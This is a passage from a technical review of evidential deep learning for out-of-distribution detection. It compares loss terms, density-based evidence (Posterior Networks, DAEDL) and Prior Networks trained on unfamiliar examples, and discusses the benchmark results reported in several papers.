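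The tuning also favours the added terms. Yu, Lou and Chen chose the learning rate and the weight of each term separately for every left-out class, using validation data that contained OOD pixels. For the posterior network, the chosen unmixing weight ranges from 0.00001 to 1. When shadows are the left-out class, the evidential network's AUROC drops sharply once the unmixing weight exceeds 0.0001. A practitioner who does not yet know the unseen class has no such data to tune on, and UCE alone has fewer settings to tune. The bitumen gain is so large that tuning is unlikely to explain all of it, but many of the other gains are small enough that tuning could explain them entirely.

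### Two terms for a probe

The evidence-predicting probe is a stricter test of UCE because the classifier and its features stay fixed and only the total evidence can change. Yu and colleagues add two terms to the probe's loss.

The first is intra-class evidence (ICE) regularisation. The probe's last hidden layer has one unit per class, and together their values form a vector q. If p̃ is the vector of class probabilities from the existing classifier, the ICE penalty is

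‖S·p̃ − q‖²

The hidden layer must then contain evidence for each class in the same proportions as the classifier's prediction. Under UCE alone, the probe could give every node the same large total regardless of its input. ICE makes that harder because the hidden layer's evidence must match the predicted proportions at each node. Yu and colleagues prove that ICE alone gives near-perfect detection in the two-class Gaussian model, again with the OOD inputs placed midway between the classes.

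Positive-confidence learning (PCL) sets a target for the total evidence itself. It treats the classifier's highest class probability, r, as the probability that the node is ID. With e for the total evidence, and the limits of 0 and 100 that Yu and colleagues use, the penalty is

max(0, 100 − e)² + ((1 − r)/r) · max(0, e)²

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the penalty is lowest at e = 100r, which the paper does not state. If the classifier gives a node's top class a probability of 0.9, the node's target is 90 units, and if the probability is 0.4, the target is 40. PCL therefore trains the probe to reproduce the classifier's confidence on a different scale.

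Yu and colleagues compared 14 methods on eight graphs: four citation networks, two co-authorship networks and two networks of products that people buy together. On each graph they used five choices of left-out classes. The table gives the average AUROC rank of nine of the methods, where 1 is best and 14 is worst.

| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, entropy | 8.4 |
| Ordinary classifier, highest probability | 9.7 |
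| Ordinary classifier, energy | 9.1 |
| Ordinary classifier, energy spread along links | 6.0 |
| Graph posterior network | 6.0 |
| Evidential graph network | 9.5 |
| Evidential graph network, vacuity spread along links | 4.9 |
| Probe, UCE alone | 9.2 |
| Probe, UCE with ICE and PCL | 3.8 |

The probe trained on UCE alone ranks slightly below softmax entropy, which needs no probe. Trained with both terms, the probe has the best average rank of the 14 methods. Ranks don't show how large the differences are, so the AUROC figures for individual graphs are more informative.

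The clearest case is OGBN-Arxiv, a citation network of about 169,000 papers in 40 subject classes, 15 of which the test leaves out. The probe scores about 67% with UCE alone, 76.7% with ICE added, and 84.0% with both ICE and PCL. The last two scores have standard deviations below one point. On PubMed, which has only two classes after one is removed, adding both terms leaves the average rank at 8.8. Adding PCL to ICE raises the AUROC from 67.4% to 68.4%, but the standard deviations are about four points.

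The reason the regularised probe does so well is unclear. If PCL worked perfectly and acted alone, vacuity would put nodes in the same order as the classifier's highest probability, which has an average rank of only 9.7. The probe's advantage must therefore come from departing from that order. The probe might smooth out errors in the classifier's confidence, because a small network gives similar evidence to nodes with similar features. ICE may also contribute, since it uses the whole vector of class probabilities. The ablation adds ICE first and then PCL, so it does not show what PCL does without ICE.

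Averaging scores between linked nodes may also contribute to the probe's improvement from 9.2 to 3.8. Averaging vacuity this way improves the evidential graph network almost as much, from 9.5 to 4.9, without any change to its loss. Yu and colleagues say this step also applies to the probe, so the probe's scores may already include it.

On some graphs, the features matter at least as much as the added terms. On the Amazon Photos network, ICE and PCL together raise the probe's AUROC from 84.7% to 86.7%. In a separate comparison, replacing the pre-trained graph convolutional network with a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, raises the AUROC from 86.5% to 93.5%.

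Yu and colleagues tuned the weights of ICE and PCL on one choice of left-out classes and reused those weights for the other choices. This is fairer than tuning them separately for every class, but it still requires one set of known OOD examples.

### Total evidence as an energy score

Shen and colleagues' comparison with an energy-based detector suggests why evidence works as a detection score. In a Dirichlet-based classifier, −log S corresponds to that detector's energy. It is high for unfamiliar inputs and ranks inputs in the same order as vacuity. On this reading, the Dirichlet distribution is a convenient way to train an energy score, and the classifier can achieve a good AUROC even if the distribution's spread does not represent epistemic uncertainty.

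This makes detection above chance less surprising. S is large when at least one class output is large, and training makes the network produce large outputs in response to features of the known classes. Every output may be lower for an unfamiliar photograph that lacks those features, but this is an assumption about how the network extrapolates.

The graph benchmark gives some independent support. The average rank is 9.1 for the energy of an ordinary classifier, 9.5 for the vacuity of the evidential network and 9.2 for the vacuity of the UCE-trained probe. Spreading the score along links improves the first two. PCL also has the same form as the energy detector's training objective, with one squared penalty for the ID threshold and another for the OOD threshold. The energy detector needs real OOD examples for the second penalty, while PCL applies it to every node, weighted by the classifier's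 uncertainty.

To test whether the loss matters, Shen and colleagues replaced it with a much cruder one. For a training example with label y, the new loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the predicted parameters and those of a fixed target, which is 1 + 1/λ for class y and 1 for every other class. This loss does not average over a Dirichlet. On photographs, detection was about as good as with the original objectives, so the expected cross-entropy does not explain why these models detect well. However, the experiment does not test two features that the losses share. Both push evidence on training inputs towards the same level, and neither sets a level for unfamiliar inputs unless the method adds OOD data.

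They repeated the swap on three clusters of points in a plane, where one can plot uncertainty everywhere. A network that took evidence directly from its outputs could not distinguish the clusters from the empty regions around them, whether it was trained on the crude loss or on an objective equivalent to entropy-regularised UCE. Models that used OOD training data or density estimates separated the regions under both losses.

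On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the same kind of direct model reached AUROCs between 87% and 99% on four OOD test sets. The same objective therefore fails on a simple problem with two features but does well on photographs. A likely reason is that an image network learns many features that respond to specific visual patterns, and an unfamiliar photograph can fail to activate them, whereas in the two-feature problem a point far from the clusters just has larger coordinates.

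### Training-set size and the entropy weight

Shen and colleagues also tested the prediction that the evidence these models assign does not depend on the amount of training data. They trained models on samples of different sizes and used mutual information to measure uncertainty on a held-out test set. Mutual information is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the average entropy of the class distributions drawn from the Dirichlet, and it is zero when the Dirichlet is a point mass. As the training set grew, test accuracy rose but mutual information stayed almost constant, both on real data and on the clusters in a plane.

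The score is therefore not useful for deciding whether to collect more data. However, the test covers only ID inputs, so it provides no evidence about OOD detection.

In the other experiment, which measured OOD detection, Shen and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 with λ at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. They averaged the AUROC over four OOD sets: house numbers, clothing, small photographs of other objects, and distorted CIFAR-10 images. Smaller values of λ, which weaken the entropy term, generally gave better detection. This is hard to reconcile with the term's original purpose, which was to keep the Dirichlet from becoming too concentrated.

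Shen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the much higher evidence target on ID inputs. That can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying every S by 1,000 would leave the AUROC unchanged. A smaller λ must also change which inputs get more evidence than others, perhaps through the features the network learns. It also trains a sharper classifier as well as a more confident one. With ten classes, when the label is certain, the optimal mean probability of that label is 11/20, or 55%, at λ = 0.1 and 99.9% at λ = 0.0001.

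The sweep stops at 0.0001, so it does not test UCE without the entropy term. The trend cannot be extrapolated to zero, because evidence has no finite target there and the result depends on when training stops.

### Evidence and misclassified inputs

Low evidence can also mean that the classifier is likely to be wrong about a familiar input. Davies, Roig Vilamala and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, found that in image and language models the Dirichlet strength sometimes differed systematically between classes. They traced this to misclassification, with the model assigning less evidence to the classes it got wrong more often. They hypothesize that the KL penalty on wrong-class evidence ties epistemic uncertainty to aleatoric uncertainty. This is consistent with the penalty's effect at the optimum, where an input with an ambiguous label gets much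 less evidence than a clear one.

Such a signal is useful for withholding doubtful answers, but it can weaken OOD detection. If the evidence is low on ID inputs that are hard to classify, those inputs can have vacuity as high as OOD inputs and cause false alarms. On Pavia, the evidential network misclassifies about a quarter of its ID pixels, so there could be many such false alarms.

The graph papers use vacuity to detect OOD inputs and the mean prediction to detect misclassifications. The loss terms they add mostly affect OOD detection. On Pavia, the evidential network's AUROC for misclassification detection is 77.4% with the teacher and 78.8% with unmixing and total variation, compared with 79.0% for a softmax network. In the benchmark on eight graphs, the probe trained on UCE alone has the best average rank for misclassification detection, 3.0, and adding ICE and PCL worsens it to 3.5.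 A model can therefore be among the best at detecting misclassifications while being one of the weaker ones at OOD detection.

### From graphs to separate images

All four graph terms act on every node, so even the unlabelled nodes of the left-out classes contribute to the gradient. In the Pavia ablation, unmixing uses the spectra of the same bitumen pixels that the network must later detect. This is legitimate when the whole scene is available before training, as it often is with satellite or aerial images, but it is a different problem from deciding whether a new photograph is in-distribution.

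Unmixing also depends on the physics of the sensor. A photograph of a truck is not a weighted average of photographs of dogs and ships, so photographs have no equivalent of reference spectra. Total variation requires inputs that are arranged in space, and separate photographs are not.

ICE and PCL need only a classifier's predictions and would be easy to apply to photographs. Yu and colleagues name image and text classification as future work. But if only labelled training images were available, PCL would have few images that should receive less evidence, because a well-trained classifier is highly confident on most of its training set. At r = 0.99 the target is 99 units of evidence, and nearly every image would have almost the same target. Reproducing the graph setting would require unlabelled photographs from the place where the model will run, including some unfamiliar ones.

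The Pavia ablation has no run that applies unmixing to the labelled pixels alone, so the rise from 72.7% to 90.8% combines the benefit of a better objective with the benefit of training on the test scene.

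## Tests of evidence computed from feature density

The main response to the criticism of UCE is to keep the loss and change how the model computes evidence. A density parameterisation estimates how common an input's features are in the training data and computes evidence from this density estimate. Evidence must then fall in parts of feature space that contain no training data, even though the loss is never evaluated there.

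### How Posterior Networks compute evidence

In a Posterior Network, an encoder turns the input x into a short feature vector z. For each class c, a normalising flow then estimates p(z|c), the density of such vectors among training examples of that class. A normalising flow starts from a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, and reshapes it with a series of invertible functions. It can compute the density at any point exactly by tracking how much these functions stretch or compress the space there. The network multiplies each density by N_c, the number of training examples in class c, and adds 1:

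α_c = 1 + N_c p(z|c)

The encoder and the flows train together on entropy-regularised UCE. The formula resembles Bayesian counting from a flat prior, but N_c p(z|c) is not a real count, because a density is an amount per unit of volume. Halving every coordinate of a six-dimensional feature vector multiplies all densities by 2⁶ = 64, although the features carry the same information. The ranking of inputs by total evidence stays the same, but their vacuities change.

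Natural Posterior Networks, which Charpentier and colleagues introduced in 2021, use one flow, however many classes there are. The density from this flow sets the total evidence, and a classification layer on the same features divides it among the classes. The method also covers outputs other than classes, such as counts. Posterior Networks, by contrast, have one density per class. A summary table in the 2024 paper by Shen and colleagues swaps the two designs, but the paper's text describes Posterior Networks correctly.

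Graph Posterior Networks average the evidence of a Posterior Network across the graph, with weights that favour nodes a short random walk away. A node with no evidence of its own can therefore gain some from its neighbours. If 90% of the weight falls on nodes of known classes with 100 units of evidence each, the node ends up with at least 90 units. This averaging may have contributed to the 30.6% AUROC on Pavia's bitumen under UCE alone, since the Pavia graph links pixels with similar spectra.

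### What a normalised density guarantees

A density integrates to one, so the total evidence of a Posterior Network integrates to N, the number of training examples. The region where total evidence is at least t therefore has a volume of at most N/t. With 1,000 training examples, for instance, the region where total evidence is at least ten has a volume of at most 100. By contrast, the evidence of the linear layer from the theory above exceeds any threshold over a region of infinite volume.

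The table compares the linear layer with evidence from the true class densities in the same two-class Gaussian model. Here the model has one feature with variance 1 in each class, class means of 2 and −2, and 500 training examples per class.

| Feature value | Linear layer: total evidence | Linear layer: vacuity | Density: total evidence | Density: vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (midpoint) | 2 | 0.50 | 54 | 0.036 |
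| 2 (class mean) | 55 | 0.035 | 200 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 2,981 | 0.0007 | 27 | 0.069 |
| 6 | 163,000 | 0.00001 | 0.07 | 0.97 |

With the linear layer, OOD inputs that lie beyond the known classes receive more evidence than in-distribution inputs. Computing evidence from feature density removes this reversed ranking, because the evidence then falls beyond the class mean, where the linear layer's evidence grows fastest.

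The guarantee holds only in feature space. Suppose the inputs have a second feature that is close to 0 for both classes, and an OOD input lies at (2, 100). If the encoder keeps both features, the density there is practically zero. But the second feature does not help separate the classes, so an encoder can drop it without losing accuracy. The OOD input then lands exactly on a class mean and gets 200 units of evidence. This problem, called feature collapse, would occur even with a perfect density model, because the encoder has already removed the difference between the OOD input and in-distribution inputs near (2, 0).

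UCE does not prevent feature collapse, and under joint training the encoder can lower the loss by compressing its features. The entropy weight in the original Posterior Networks sets a target of 100,000 units of evidence. If a class has 5,000 training examples and its features follow a six-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the evidence at the centre is only about 20. Shrinking the standard deviation to 0.24 raises it to about 100,000. Normalisation therefore does not limit evidence on ID inputs if the encoder can shrink their clusters. Tighter clusters could improve detection because the density falls off faster around them, but only if the encoder maps OOD inputs outside them.

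### Detection results for Posterior Networks

Charpentier and colleagues published the first detection results in 2020. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2024) reprinted them beside a 2023 run of the standard evidential model, which uses squared error and no density. The table gives AUPR in percent, with in-distribution images as the positive class. Models trained on MNIST were tested on detecting Japanese characters (KMNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and models trained on CIFAR-10 on detecting house numbers (SVHN).

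| Method and score | KMNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior Network, Dirichlet strength | 94.6 | 97.2 | 77.7 |
| Posterior Network, highest mean probability | 95.8 | 97.8 | 80.2 |
| Dropout, highest probability | 94.0 | 96.6 | 51.4 |
| Forward-KL Prior Network, strength | 93.4 | 98.2 | 43.2 |
| Reverse-KL Prior Network, strength | 53.8 | 72.2 | 49.4 |
| Standard evidential model (2023), strength | 96.3 | 98.1 | 79.1 |

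On SVHN, the Posterior Network was far ahead of the other methods from 2020, including dropout, which averages several passes with random units switched off, and two Prior Networks that had only uniform noise as OOD training data. But the 2023 evidential model, which doesn't estimate density, did slightly better on all three tests than the Posterior Network did when scored by its Dirichlet strength. These small differences mean little, because the evidential model's standard deviation on SVHN was 3.7 points and different groups ran the two methods. The original results therefore don't show that density caused the Posterior Network's lead.

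Shen and colleagues provide a closer comparison. Their benchmark includes Belief Matching, which takes evidence directly from the network's outputs and trains on the variational loss, which is equivalent to entropy-regularised UCE under a flat prior. All three methods in the table therefore have the same kind of objective, although each used its own recommended settings. The table gives AUROCs in percent, averaged here over four OOD sets.

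| Training data and score | Belief Matching (direct) | Posterior Network | Natural Posterior Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mutual information | 94.3 | 91.8 | 20.0 |
| CIFAR-10, differential entropy | 94.1 | 92.7 | 63.0 |
| CIFAR-100, mutual information | 70.6 | 67.3 | 48.7 |
| CIFAR-100, differential entropy | 67.9 | 70.4 | 54.6 |

The Posterior Network does slightly worse than the direct model on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which model does better depends on the score. Estimating density therefore brings no consistent benefit here.

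The Natural Posterior Network's 20.0% is much worse than chance. For a ten-class Dirichlet whose parameters are all at least 1, mutual information is roughly 4/S, almost regardless of the mean. Unless rounding errors distorted the scores, most OOD images must therefore have received more evidence than most ID images. Differential entropy also depends on how the evidence is divided between the classes. High but evenly divided evidence for the OOD images would explain why the same network scores 63.0% with differential entropy.

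### The two-dimensional feature plot

In an appendix, Shen and colleagues investigated why density did not help. They trained a Posterior Network with only two latent features so that they could plot the whole feature space. They coloured the plane by differential entropy and marked where the encoder placed ID and OOD inputs. The flows worked as intended, giving low uncertainty around the ID features and high uncertainty in the empty regions. But the encoder had placed the OOD inputs among the ID features, so the network could not distinguish them.

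The heading for this experiment states that density models may fail at moderate dimension, and the text mentions the difficulty of density estimation in high-dimensional spaces. The plot instead supports the explanation that the encoder failed, because a two-dimensional density is easy to estimate and the flows did it well. An encoder that compresses photographs into two numbers must also discard far more information than one with six or sixteen features. The plot has no detection scores and does not compare different numbers of features, so it shows that feature collapse can happen but not how often it happens at the sizes used in practice.

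This explanation is consistent with the success of density-based models in the same paper's experiment on clusters in a plane, where the input had only two features.

### Applying density after training

Yoon and Kim propose Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning (DAEDL), which leaves density out of the training objective. They first trained a softmax network and a standard evidential model on two crescent-shaped classes in a plane. Both were uncertain mainly along the boundary between the crescents and confident almost everywhere else, including at the OOD points. The linear theory predicts the same pattern.

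DAEDL trains on squared error with the KL penalty on wrong-class evidence, so it does not test UCE. It sets each Dirichlet parameter to the exponential of a raw output, without adding 1. Yoon and Kim argue that the added 1 can weaken a clear prediction. For example, with three classes and evidence of 1, 0 and 0, adding 1 to each value gives the favoured class a probability of only 0.5.

After training, DAEDL fits a Gaussian to the feature vectors of each class and adds these Gaussians up, weighted by class size. It takes the logarithm of the resulting density at a test input and rescales it so that the lowest value in the training set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Values outside this range become 0 or 1. The result, s, multiplies every raw output g_c:

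α_c = exp(s · g_c)

If the raw outputs are 6, 0 and 0, the Dirichlet is about Dir(403, 1, 1) at s = 1, about Dir(20, 1, 1) at s = 0.5, and flat at s = 0. However, lower density can also increase the strength. If the raw outputs are −1, −2 and −2, the strength rises from 0.64 at s = 1 to 3 at s = 0, so the less familiar input appears to have more support. This cannot happen if the raw outputs add up to zero or more. The KL penalty makes such cases less likely on ID inputs by pulling wrong-class parameters towards 1, but it does not apply to OOD inputs.

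Yoon and Kim prove that the prediction becomes uniform as the input moves infinitely far from the training data. The proof assumes that the features also move infinitely far from the training features, so it does not cover feature collapse, which the method needs to avoid.

They also prove that uncertainty rises with the average distance to the training features, assuming that the rescaled density always falls as this distance grows. That assumption fails when the training features form two separate clusters. In the one-feature example above, a class mean is farther from the training data on average than the midpoint is (about 2.4 compared with 2.0), but the density there is almost four times higher.

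DAEDL uses spectral normalisation to make the feature space more regular. It limits how much each layer can stretch distances, so inputs that are close together get features that are close together. But distant inputs can still get identical features, since even a constant function satisfies the limit. Yoon and Kim cite a result that rules this out for residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input. If each correction scales distances by at most a factor a < 1, then k blocks preserve at least (1 − a)^k of any distance. With ten blocks and a = 0.9, this guarantees only one ten-billionth of the original distance. The result does not apply to VGG-16, the network in their CIFAR-10 experiments, which has no residual connections.

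Their ablation on CIFAR-10 separates the effects of density and spectral normalisation. Detection is measured by AUPR in percent, with Dirichlet strength as the score and ID images again as the positive class.

| Version | Accuracy | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard evidential model | 83.6 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| Exponential parameters | 88.6 | 80.5 | 83.7 |
| Exponential parameters, density | 88.6 | 85.0 | 87.5 |
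| Exponential parameters, spectral normalisation | 91.1 | 84.6 | 87.5 |
| All three | 91.1 | 85.5 | 88.2 |

Without spectral normalisation, adding density improves detection by about four points on both sets. The loss and accuracy stay the same, so this is good evidence that the features contained information that the direct outputs did not use. Spectral normalisation alone gives nearly the same improvement. With it, adding density improves detection by only 1.0 point on SVHN, which is within the variation between runs, and 0.7 on CIFAR-100. Most of DAEDL's improvement over the standard model is therefore possible without estimating density.

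Yoon and Kim also tested corrupted versions of the ID images, using the highest mean probability as the score. On CIFAR-10, DAEDL reached an AUPR of 57.9% for the mildest corruptions and 77.7% for the most severe, compared with 56.4% and 75.0% for an ordinary softmax classifier. The standard evidential model did worse than softmax at every severity.

### Separate estimates of labels and density

In February 2026, Carlotti and colleagues proposed estimating density and class probabilities with two separately trained models. They base the design on a Bayesian account of evidential training in which every training example has its own class probabilities, independent of the others, and its label counts as ν observations. The exact posterior for an example with label y therefore has ν units of evidence for class y and none for any other class. They prove that, with a flat prior, training on entropy-regularised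 UCE with λ = 1/ν makes the network approximate all these posteriors at once.

This account helps to explain the behaviour on OOD inputs. Because the lists are independent, the training labels contain no information about a new input, so its exact posterior is the flat prior, with a vacuity of 1. Any evidence the trained network gives a new input, ID or OOD, comes from how it generalises.

Carlotti and colleagues checked the predicted vacuity on 100,000 points in two well-separated clusters. With ν = 10, the formula 2/(2 + ν) gives 0.167, and the trained network's average vacuity was also 0.167. The match was similarly close for five other values of ν between 1 and 500.

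They replace the fixed ν with an amount that depends on the input. The number of training examples close to x is roughly proportional to n p(x), where n is the size of the training set and p(x) is the input density. Multiplying by the probability of each class gives

α_c = 1 + n p(x) p(c|x)

By Bayes' rule, n p(x) p(c|x) equals N_c p(x|c), the evidence in a Posterior Network that uses the input itself as its features. The two methods differ in how they estimate this quantity. Carlotti and colleagues combine one density model with any classifier, even one not trained by gradient descent, such as a random forest. The experiments do not include Natural Posterior Networks, which also pair one density with a classifier but train the two together.

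### The concentration theorem

Carlotti and colleagues prove that, if the density model and the classifier both converge to the truth, the Dirichlet at inputs from the training distribution concentrates on the true class probabilities as n grows. The added 1s become negligible relative to n p(x), so the mean approaches p(c|x). The variance of each class probability is at most 1/(4(S + 1)), so it approaches zero as S grows. Under entropy-regularised UCE with a fixed λ, S stays at C + 1/λ, so the variance does not approach zero.

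The theorem does not cover OOD inputs, but their evidence grows too. A Gaussian density is positive everywhere, so n times that density eventually becomes large at any fixed input. In practice, raw log-densities in many dimensions can be so negative that their exponentials round to zero, so Carlotti and colleagues standardize them with the training mean and standard deviation before using them.

On CIFAR-10, where n is 40,000, an image with an average log-density therefore gets about 40,000 units of evidence. An image five standard deviations below the average gets 270 units and a vacuity of 0.04, and one ten standard deviations below gets 1.8 units and a vacuity of 0.85. With a hundred times as much training data and the same log-densities, the last image would get 180 units and a vacuity of 0.05. A fixed vacuity threshold would therefore stop working, although the ranking of the images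 would not change.

The Brier score measures the squared error of the mean prediction, and for OOD inputs Carlotti and colleagues take the uniform distribution as the correct answer. On CIFAR-100 images, the full method scores 0.33, where 0 is perfect, so it is still too confident about many of them. Removing n lowers that score to 0.0004 but raises the Brier score on familiar images from 0.10 to 0.77, because nearly every prediction becomes almost uniform.

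### Experiments with the separate estimates

Carlotti and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of data. For MNIST, they estimated density directly from the pixels with a normalising flow. For CIFAR-10, they trained a classifier with spectral normalisation and then fitted a Gaussian for each class to its 640 features. For spectra from the LAMOST telescope, they fitted Gaussians to 32 features, with galaxies and quasars as ID classes and stars as OOD inputs. With MNIST as the ID data, the new method and DAEDL both had AUROCs above 99.8% on two sets of unfamiliar characters. The other tests were harder, and the table gives AUROC in percent, plus accuracy on CIFAR-10.

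| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 as OOD | SVHN as OOD | Stars as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate density and classifier | 95.0 | 90.0 | 96.6 | 67.9 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96.1 | 90.7 | 96.3 | 74.3 |
| Dropout | 95.3 | 88.3 | 88.0 | 49.7 |
| Standard evidential model | 75.4 | 75.9 | 75.2 | 49.3 |
| DAEDL | 88.8 | 83.2 | 86.1 | 57.5 |
| Posterior Network | 81.7 | 76.9 | 77.6 | 53.2 |

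The method performs about as well as an ensemble on photographs while running only one classifier. On the spectra, the ensemble is clearly better.

The lead over other Dirichlet-based classifiers is less informative. DAEDL and the Posterior Network used their own, less accurate networks on CIFAR-10, so the comparison also reflects differences in architecture. The standard evidential model used the same network, but its accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points. On the spectra, DAEDL's accuracy equalled the share of quasars, which suggests it assigned every spectrum to the majority class.

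Results for the same method also vary widely between papers. The Posterior Network scored 77.6% on SVHN here, while Shen and colleagues measured 94.4% with mutual information on the same pair of datasets. Its accuracy was also lower here, at 81.7% compared with 88.4% in their test. With differences this large, comparing methods that each have their own network gives little evidence about the value of the density formula.

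The ablation shows that the new method's detection performance comes from the density. On CIFAR-10, density without the classifier gives AUROCs of 90.0% and 96.9%, the same as the full method in that run, while the classifier without density gives 50.4% and 50.1%. The class probabilities add up to one, so the total evidence is n p(x), and the classifier has no effect on vacuity. If a constant replaces the density, every input has the same vacuity, which is why the AUROC is near 50%. The classifier's outputs might still contain information about familiarity that another score, such as the entropy of its predictions, could use to detect OOD inputs.

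Carlotti and colleagues also added random noise to the standardised log-densities. The AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 90.1% to 87.3% with noise of two standard deviations, and to 80.0% with five. Many OOD images must therefore have had log-densities far below those of ID images. But independent noise is a mild test because it does not reproduce the systematic error of feature collapse, which gives a whole group of unfamiliar inputs high density. The CIFAR-10 and telescope experiments are exposed to this error because they estimate the density of learned features, whereas the theory concerns the density of inputs.

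The training loss can affect detection in this method only by shaping the features. On MNIST it has no effect, because the density model uses raw pixels. On CIFAR-10, Carlotti and colleagues did not compare features from classifiers trained with different losses, so any effect is unmeasured. Fitting the same kind of Gaussians to features from a network trained with UCE and from one trained with ordinary cross-entropy would show whether UCE makes feature collapse more or less common.

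## Tests of objectives that add missing information

Density-based models change how evidence is computed and leave the loss almost unchanged. Other methods change the training objective instead. Some train the network on examples of unfamiliar inputs, much as the graph regularisers use unlabelled nodes. Others train it on the predictions of several networks, or change only the prior, the penalty or the activation.

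### Prior Networks with OOD examples

A reverse-KL Prior Network trains on labelled ID examples and on OOD examples. For an ID example, the target is a sharp Dirichlet with ν units of evidence for the correct class. The loss on these examples is equivalent to entropy-regularised UCE with λ = 1/ν. For an OOD example, the loss is a weight γ times the KL divergence from the predicted Dirichlet to the flat Dirichlet.

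The combined optimum has a simple form, although neither of the two papers discussed below derives it. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of the ID and OOD training inputs at x. Minimising a weighted sum of two reverse-KL divergences averages the evidence in their targets, so

total evidence at x = ν · p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + γ · p_out(x))

The network therefore learns to distinguish the two training sets. With ν = 100 and γ = 5, an input found only in the ID set gets 100 units of evidence, one found only in the OOD set gets none, and one equally common in both gets about 17. This objective constrains evidence outside the ID data, but only where the OOD set has examples. If x resembles neither set, both densities are close to zero and the evidence again depends on how the network extrapolates.

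A poorly chosen OOD set can therefore leave most unfamiliar inputs unconstrained. In the 2020 comparison by Charpentier and colleagues, the two Prior Networks trained with uniform noise were poor at detecting house numbers, with AUPRs of 43% and 49%. But the choice of noise may not be the only cause. *R-EDL* (Chen, Gao and Xu, 2024) lists the same detection figures beside accuracies of 27% and 65% on CIFAR-10, so these networks had not learned the familiar classes properly either.

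### Pushing OOD parameters below one

In *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020) argue that a Prior Network can confuse ambiguous ID inputs with OOD inputs. They compare two Dirichlet distributions that both have a strength of 102. Dir(0.01, 0.01, 101.98), for a clear input, has a mutual information of 0.0008, while Dir(34, 34, 34), for an ambiguous input, has a mutual information of 0.0097.

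This example exaggerates the problem, because the target for a clear label keeps the wrong-class parameters at 1. Dir(100, 1, 1) has the same strength and a mutual information of 0.0083, close to the ambiguous input's value, while the flat Dirichlet has 0.27. At the optimum, both vacuity and mutual information would distinguish the ambiguous input from an OOD input.

However, trained networks do show the problem. On CIFAR-10, the strength of a reverse-KL Prior Network separated correctly classified from misclassified images with an AUROC of 88.7%, so misclassified images tended to get less evidence. This may be because an odd-looking ID image resembles the OOD training images, which lowers its evidence according to the formula above.

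Nandy and colleagues replace the KL loss with ordinary cross-entropy and a separate term for the strength, so their variant does not use UCE. The Dirichlet parameters are exponentials of the raw outputs z_c, with no 1 added. The loss on an ID example is

cross-entropy − (λ_in/C) · Σ sigmoid(z_c)

On an OOD example, the cross-entropy compares the prediction with a uniform distribution, and λ_out replaces λ_in. The sigmoid stays between 0 and 1, so the reward for larger outputs levels off. If an exponential replaces the sigmoid, the term can overwhelm the cross-entropy, and in practice the training loss became undefined.

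The important choice is a negative λ_out, which pushes the raw outputs on OOD examples below zero. A raw output of −5 gives a Dirichlet parameter of about 0.007. A Dirichlet with ten such parameters puts nearly all its mass on probability vectors where one class has a probability close to 1, with each class equally likely to be that one. Samples from it resemble the predictions of several models that are all confident but contradict each other.

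The table gives AUROCs in percent for VGG-16 image classifiers. The CIFAR-10 models used CIFAR-100 as OOD training data, and the CIFAR-100 models used CIFAR-10. The test sets are TinyImageNet, which contains small photographs of many objects, and LSUN, which contains scenes.

| Method and score | CIFAR-10: TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10: LSUN | CIFAR-100: TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100: LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
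| Ordinary classifier, highest probability | 88.9 | 90.3 | 68.8 | 72.5 |
| Ordinary classifier with OOD training, highest probability | 98.2 | 98.4 | 89.5 | 92.2 |
| Reverse-KL Prior Network, strength | 97.8 | 98.7 | 83.8 | 89.3 |
| New loss, positive λ_out, strength | 98.0 | 98.3 | 92.2 | 95.0 |
| New loss, negative λ_out, strength | 97.7 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 96.5 |
| New loss, negative λ_out, differential entropy | 6.0 | 5.0 | 38.1 | 31.5 |

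Training on OOD examples accounts for most of the improvement. An ordinary classifier trained to give uniform predictions on them gains about 9 points on TinyImageNet with CIFAR-10 and 21 with CIFAR-100, where it beats the reverse-KL Prior Network. The negative λ_out adds about two points with CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10, it slightly lowers the results for strength but raises those for mutual information to 99.0% and 99.3%, and for the highest probability to 99.0% and 99.2%.

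The last row shows that differential entropy, a score that works for other Prior Networks, ranks most OOD inputs as more in-distribution than ID inputs. This is a side effect of concentrating the Dirichlet in the corners of the simplex, which makes its differential entropy very low.

Scores were much lower on STL-10, another set of object photographs, where the best CIFAR-10 model reached 85.3%. But STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so most of its images show familiar objects. A detector that flagged all of them would be responding to a difference between the datasets rather than to new classes.

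### When OOD training fails

Shen and colleagues also trained a reverse-KL Prior Network on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as OOD training data, and measured an AUROC of 74.0% on TinyImageNet. Nandy and colleagues reported 97.8% for the same method, datasets and score (mutual information). In the tests by Shen and colleagues, Belief Matching reached 87.4% without OOD training data.

A mismatch between the training and test OOD sets can't explain all of this. For the CIFAR-100 models, Shen and colleagues used different TinyImageNet images for OOD training and testing. The Prior Network was explicitly trained to output no evidence for the OOD training images, but it was still the weaker detector, scoring 61.6% compared with 71.4% for Belief Matching.

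Shen and colleagues trace the conflicting results in the literature to architecture, in particular to BatchNorm, a layer that rescales features. Removing it improved the Prior Network's OOD detection. BatchNorm uses the current batch's mean and variance during training but stored averages at test time. If ID and OOD examples arrive in separate batches, the rescaling could hide differences between them during training or change the features at test time, but Shen and colleagues did not test this mechanism. They also found that the training and validation losses fluctuated strongly, which they attribute to a conflict between the ID and OOD objectives.

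### Distilling several networks into one Dirichlet

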